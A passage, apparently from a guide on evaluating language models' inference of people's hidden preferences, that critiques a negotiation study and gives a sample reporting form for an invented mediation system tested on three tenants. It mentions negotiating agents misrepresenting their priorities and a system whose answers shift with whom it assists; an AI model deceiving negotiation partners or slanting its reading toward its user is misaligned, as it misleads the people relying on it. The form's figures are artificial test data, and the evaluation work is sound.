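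Predicting a partner's belief is also an indirect test of whether a model follows the message. A simpler test would be to label the top priority each agent stated and mark the same answers against both the stated and the true priority. The agents could misrepresent their priorities in half of the negotiations, so the two should sometimes differ. If the model usually gave the stated priority in those cases, the researchers' conclusion would have much stronger support. It would also help to know how often the transcripts revealed the true priority, since even a perfect reader might not have scored much above 51.2%.

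The finding about the model's own stake is more secure. Using a single model helps here, because the comparison is between two answers by the same reader to the same question. The gap also appeared whichever model family played the partner and whichever side it was on, ranging from 13.8 to 17.5 points. Another reader might still be more or less prone to the error.

### A reporting form

A tester can put the results of these checks on one page. The form below is for an invented system, tested on the workshop meeting. The tester asked about each tenant ten times, because language models can give different answers to the same question.

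| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Helping a mediator find trades among the four issues |
| Target | Private preference |
| Exact question | "If this person could settle one issue exactly as they liked, and nobody would know that they had chosen it, which would it be: the Saturday slot, the rent share, the noise limit or evening opening?" |
| Source of the key | Confidential forms that the tenants filled in after signing the agreement |
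| Agreement between keys | Positions and private preferences: 2 of 3 tenants. Private preferences and interests: 2 of 3 |
| Repetition baseline | 20 of 30 answers right (67%) |
| System's average | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Divergent items: position and preference | Ben. System 5 of 10, baseline 0 of 10 |
| Divergent items: preference and interest | Ana. System 10 of 10, baseline 10 of 10 |
| Unanswerable items | 0 of 3. Ben twice asked what a proposal would do to the rent |
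| Results per participant | Ana 10 of 10, Ben 5 of 10, Chloe 9 of 10 |
| Wrong answers | Ben: noise limit 4 times, Saturday slot once. Chloe: noise limit once |
| Same transcript, different user | Right about Ben 3 times in 10 when assisting Ana, 8 in 10 when assisting Chloe, 5 in 10 when assisting nobody (the main test) |

On average, the system was 13 points better than repetition, but all of this gain came from Ben, and the system did slightly worse than repetition on Chloe. Its usual mistake about Ben was to repeat his demand.

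The last row is a reason for caution because the system was right about Ben more often when it was assisting the tenant who shares his top priority. With ten answers in each case, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as three versus eight about 7% of the time, so the tester should ask more often before drawing a conclusion. But asking a hundred times about Ben would only measure how consistently the system infers his preferences. To learn how well it infers the preferences of people who conceal them, the tester needs to test it on more such people.

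In a larger test, the tester can publish the individual answers in a separate file and use the form to report how many participants the system usually got wrong and what those participants had in common, such as being short of money.

Publishing results for each participant can also reveal their private preferences. Anyone from the workshop who saw this form would learn that Ben cares most about the rent, and replacing his name with a number wouldn't hide his identity in a group of three. For a real meeting, the tester should get each person's consent before publishing, or combine the results with those from other meetings. In a role-play, the preferences belong to the characters, so the tester can usually publish the whole form.
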